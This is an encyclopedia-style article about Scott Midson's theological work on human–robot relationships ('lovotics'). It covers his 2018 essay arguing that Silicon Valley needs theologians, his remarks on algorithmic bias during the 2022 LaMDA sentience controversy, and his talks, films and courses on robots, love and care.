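Lovotics, a blend of "love" and "robotics", is the design of robots that people will want to have relationships with. It is a central subject of Midson's *Imag(in)ing Human–Robot Relationships* (2024), a chapter in *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence*. He has also taught a short course on lovotics. Sarum College's *AI and Theology* describes the theme as a conflict between desires and responsibilities.

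Midson starts by observing that people define robots through their relationships with them. If a robot appears to have emotions and to act for itself, people assume it has a mind and expect it to return their affection. He argues that, with current technology, it will always disappoint them because, unlike a partner, who is someone else, a robot is largely reducible to the person using it. He criticises such relationships as anthropomorphic, because people see human qualities in the machine, and as anthropocentric. He then looks to relationality for other ways to imagine robots.

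This is a firmer judgement than the one he reached with O'Donnell. In 2020 they called the idea that machines only reflect their users a common assumption, and suggested that relational theory might require people to rethink it. In the later chapter, Midson uses much the same idea to criticise lovotics before moving on to relational alternatives. The two positions are compatible if a robot can help shape who people are without being their partner, as a childhood home does.

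Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, reviewed the volume for the *Church Times* (Croft, 2025, *Book review*). He particularly enjoyed Midson's chapter and was pleased to learn the word "lovotics". He complained that the book as a whole had largely missed the rise of large language models such as ChatGPT, and that it gave too much attention to speculative questions and too little to present ones such as young people's mental health, jobs and the environmental impact of AI.

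Midson's chapter has a problem of timing, though it isn't really speculative, since people already live with companion robots. Singler (2023), in *Forthcoming the Cambridge Companion to Religion and AI*, announced in March 2023 that the final draft was almost ready, only a few months after ChatGPT's release. Whether robots are largely reducible to their users, as Midson claims, depends on what the robots can do. The claim is plausible for a robot pet like MiRo, whose owner supplies most of the relationship. But a robot that runs on a large language model can tell its owner things she didn't know and disagree with her, which makes it more than a reflection of her, even if it isn't a partner.

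## Public comment on Silicon Valley and artificial intelligence

Midson has written and spoken about robots for people outside universities, mostly between 2018 and 2022. His fullest public argument is "Why Silicon Valley needs theologians", an essay for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The Lincoln Theological Institute announced the essay on 10 August 2018.

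### The argument of the 2018 essay

Midson begins with the confusion he meets when he tells people he researches religion and robots. He replies that the two have a long shared history. The golem, a religious figure made of earth or clay and brought to life, is a widely recognised forerunner of the robot. Craftsmen also built some of the earliest automata as acts of worship honouring God's creative work.

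Midson suggests that the combination of religion and technology seems odd today because of secularisation, the idea that religion loses influence in society. He calls this a debatable description of the West, but thinks it has led people to associate religion with the irrational and spiritual, and technology with the rational and scientific.

Midson then turns to Jacques Ellul, who thought that people need mystery and that technology takes it away. Ellul wrote that technique, his term for rational and efficient method, "worships nothing, respects nothing" and turns everything into a means. But Midson's own examples count against this, since someone who built an automaton to praise God was using technique for worship. Midson doesn't point this out and only asks how technologies "suggest or compromise a sense of mystery", which leaves both possibilities open. He also leaves out the criticism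 of Ellul that appears in his thesis, so someone who read only the essay would think the two agreed more than they do.

Midson gives Elon Musk as an example of how people in the technology industry use religious language. Musk has compared designing AI to "summoning the demon", yet he speaks enthusiastically about a human colony on Mars. Midson thinks there could be religious support for the colony, because it would help to preserve a species made in God's image. He also mentions Skip Vaccarello, a technologist who has explored how some of his colleagues found God in Silicon Valley, in reaction to a culture they thought worshipped business, technology and money.

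The German theologian Rudolf Otto described the holy as something that fascinates people and makes them tremble. Midson says people respond to technology with a similar mix of hope and dread, so theological language can help them understand their reactions. The resemblance is loose, because Otto was writing about something wholly unlike the ordinary world, whereas people make robots and can take them apart. Surgery also inspires hope and dread, but people don't consider it holy. The comparison works better for AI systems whose developers can't fully explain their answers, although that may be only a gap in knowledge that researchers will eventually close.

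Midson expects some readers to say that talk of mystery distracts from urgent problems, such as Facebook's use of personal data, biased algorithms and the effects of automation on jobs. He agrees that these problems are crucial, but cites Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, who observes that the typical response is to develop more technology. Midson calls this attitude "solutionist" and says it shows faith in human and technological abilities, even though no fix is permanent or perfect. In his view, people in Silicon Valley mainly ask "can we do this?" when they should also ask "should we do this?", and theology can help with the second question.

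The essay neglects law and money, as does *Cyborg Theology*. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a legal response rather than a technical or theological one, took effect in May 2018, less than three months before the institute announced the essay. Facebook also made its money from advertising, so profit was probably a more important question inside the company than either of Midson's.

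### What theologians would add

Midson says Silicon Valley doesn't necessarily need religious people, and that theologians should contribute "as part of a wider crowd", alongside others who study technology philosophically. He partly accepts that people don't need a theologian to ask whether to build something. Philosophers, lawyers and hospital ethics committees regularly ask such questions without mentioning God.

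The qualification deals with the charge that theologians are claiming ethics for themselves, but it doesn't show that their absence would matter. Midson's title says that Silicon Valley "needs" theologians, while his argument mostly supports the weaker claim that they would be useful.

Unlike secular ethicists, theologians can offer a reason to value people that depends on God. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a comment piece in a Dominican journal, describes a mystery at the heart of human existence that reflects the mystery of God. Someone who believes this has a reason to resist treating people as data, whatever the benefits. This reason won't persuade an engineer who doesn't believe in God. Secular ethicists have a milder form of the same problem, because they often rely on ideas, such as human dignity, that not everyone accepts.

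The essay's appeal to "the mystery and sanctity of the human" is awkward for Midson, because in his book he criticises accounts of *imago dei* that set humans apart from other creatures. He could reply that every creature is sacred, but sanctity would then give less guidance about what technology companies owe to people in particular.

He makes a better argument when he suggests that theologians can examine "the myths we tell about ourselves and technologies". Silicon Valley has plenty of these. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) says people there have long entertained the idea that AI might lead to something like religion, and quotes Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, on "the arrival of an alien intelligence". But an atheist can do this work too. Greg Epstein, who trained as secular humanist clergy, knows religion well without believing in God. In *Silicon Valley's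 Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he finds digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the industry's thinking about AI. His example suggests that the crowd needs people who understand religion, some of whom will be theologians.

Andrew Davison, Regius Professor of Divinity at Oxford, sees a different role for theology. In *AI meets theology*, from Christ Church, Oxford, he says he wants to use theological ideas to understand what AI is and how it works, and to find suitable language for it. He says he isn't an ethicist, and his approach avoids most of the competition with secular ethics. Midson does something similar in his articles on robots as gods and priests, and the essay would have been stronger if he had used that approach more.

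Religion has also become more visible in Silicon Valley since 2018. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* relays a San Francisco Standard report from June 2026 that ordinary technology workers were embracing Christianity through meetups and events, after prominent figures such as Peter Thiel spoke publicly about their faith. Some wanted community or networking, others answers to questions that AI had raised. This makes Midson's distinction between religious people and theologians more useful, because a company can employ many Christians and still never ask whether it should build a product. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, says in the same report that people are returning to church to learn how to separate the human from the machine. Midson, by contrast, has spent much of his career questioning that separation.

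### LaMDA and human bias

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. He thought it had a soul, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022), and had been teaching it to meditate, according to RAND. Google fired him, and he accused the company of religious discrimination. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that if AI researchers agreed on anything, it was that Lemoine was wrong. The wider dispute was still unsettled in late 2026. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic was highly uncertain whether its models had moral status, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argued that AI systems aren't conscious and don't suffer.

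Midson commented on the affair in Rebecca Heilweil's article *Why Silicon Valley is fertile ground for obscure religious beliefs*, which Vox published on 30 June 2022. Religion & Politics quoted him under the same headline five days later. He set aside the question of whether robots are sentient and said that the way people make them "very much in our image" raises "another huge set of ethical issues". He explained that developers train many algorithms on entirely human data, so the results reflect human history and are "inherently biased".

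His wording recalls Genesis 1:26. Engineers take God's place in the comparison but, unlike him, have faults to pass on. This is a memorable way to explain bias, although the point doesn't depend on theology. Vice's *Google's AI Isn't Sentient, But It Is Biased and Terrible* likewise criticized some people in Silicon Valley for being preoccupied with sentience when there was already good evidence of algorithmic discrimination.

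The phrase "inherently biased" is also too broad to help a developer much. Every record of human life reflects the people who made it, so someone still has to work out which biases do harm and to whom. Midson and O'Donnell had been more specific in 2020, when they discussed algorithms in courts and banks. The claim that the data is entirely human is also out of date, since developers now train models partly on text that other models have generated. Bias remains a problem, because a model can pass on the biases it learned from people.

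In the remarks that Religion & Politics quotes, Midson discusses bias, a subject on which other commentators had already said a lot. Lemoine's claim was partly religious, so a theologian could have added something that computer scientists couldn't. Midson might have asked, for instance, what Lemoine meant by a soul and whether a machine could have one on any Christian account.

Midson's University of Manchester profile lists three other media contributions from 2022 without giving their subjects or outlets. Two are expert comments, dated 6 May and 27 July. The third is filed under "Blogs and social media" and dated 13 June, two days after the *Washington Post* published Lemoine's story, so it may also be about LaMDA.

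### Broadcasts, films and school sessions

Midson's earlier public work was mostly about robots that people might meet in daily life. The October 2018 church event with Angelo Cangelosi and Pepper was at St Chad's in Ladybarn, and the computer scientist David Rydeheard also took part. They also gave the talk at Sacred Trinity church in Salford. According to the Lincoln Theological Institute, they discussed how theological ideas of the common good can inform debate about the ethics of AI. The common good is the idea that all members of a society should be able to flourish, which raises the question of who benefits from a technology.

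His cathedral panel on robots and loneliness followed on 6 November (Lincoln Theological Institute, *Public Event, 'Robots vs Loneliness?'*, 2018), as part of a national festival of social science. The speakers were Rena Papadopoulos of Middlesex University, Beth Singler of Cambridge, Dave Cameron of Sheffield and the BBC presenter James Young. The institute later reported that they also discussed what kind of company people expect from robots and how loneliness differs from solitude. The difference matters for anyone considering a robot for an older relative, who may be happy living alone.

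On 26 November 2018 Midson was a panellist in a discussion of artificial intelligence on *Beyond Belief*, BBC Radio 4's programme about religion. Manchester Religions and Theology recommended the broadcast for British Science Week in 2022, along with his films on love and robots.

The cathedral screening on 18 November 2019 was free, with expert speakers and an audience discussion. The University of Manchester announced that the films would feature Cozmo as well as Pepper and MiRo. Creative Manchester and Scientists in Congregations, a Templeton Foundation scheme, paid for the work. In its description of the event, the university asked what it means to love robots, whether people should love them and whether robots can love people back. The second question is the "should" question from Midson's essay, in a form that a general audience can discuss without knowing about Silicon Valley.

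He had already raised similar questions in schools. Heather Lennox (2019) records a session on the ethics of robots in healthcare for Alsager High School's "Café Scientifique", and a course he developed and taught called "The Carebots are Coming". Care robots are a sensible topic for teenagers, who don't need to have read any philosophy to argue about whether they would want a machine to look after their grandparents.

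Midson spoke to religious audiences in the same period. He led sessions on AI, robotics and other computing technologies on 19 and 20 March 2019, according to the University of Manchester's *Colloquium, Whalley Abbey*. On 28 and 29 March he took part in a consultation about faith and AI at St George's House in Windsor Castle. Lennox notes that Midson had been invited.

His short course on love and robots covered topics from sexbots to robot pets. Sarum College's *About the AI and Theology* promises students a range of arguments "without presenting a particular agenda or viewpoint". This suits a classroom, but the same reluctance to recommend anything makes his essay less useful to a company deciding what to build.

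### AI questions he has addressed

In public, Midson has talked mainly about love for robots, companionship, care, bias and the religious ideas that people bring to machines. He mentions data privacy and automation only briefly in the 2018 essay, as problems others had raised.

Midson comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk when he quotes Musk's remark about the demon and mentions fears that humans will become obsolete. He treats both as evidence of how people feel about technology and doesn't say whether the danger is real. Neither the essay nor the quoted Vox remarks discuss how governments should regulate AI or mention alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. His point about bias is still relevant to alignment, because a system that learns from human behaviour can learn the bad along with the good.

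The latest press item on his University of Manchester profile is from July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other parts of the profile are out of date, so he may well have commented since then. He was still speaking about robots in May 2026, when he gave his talk on robot doppelgängers.
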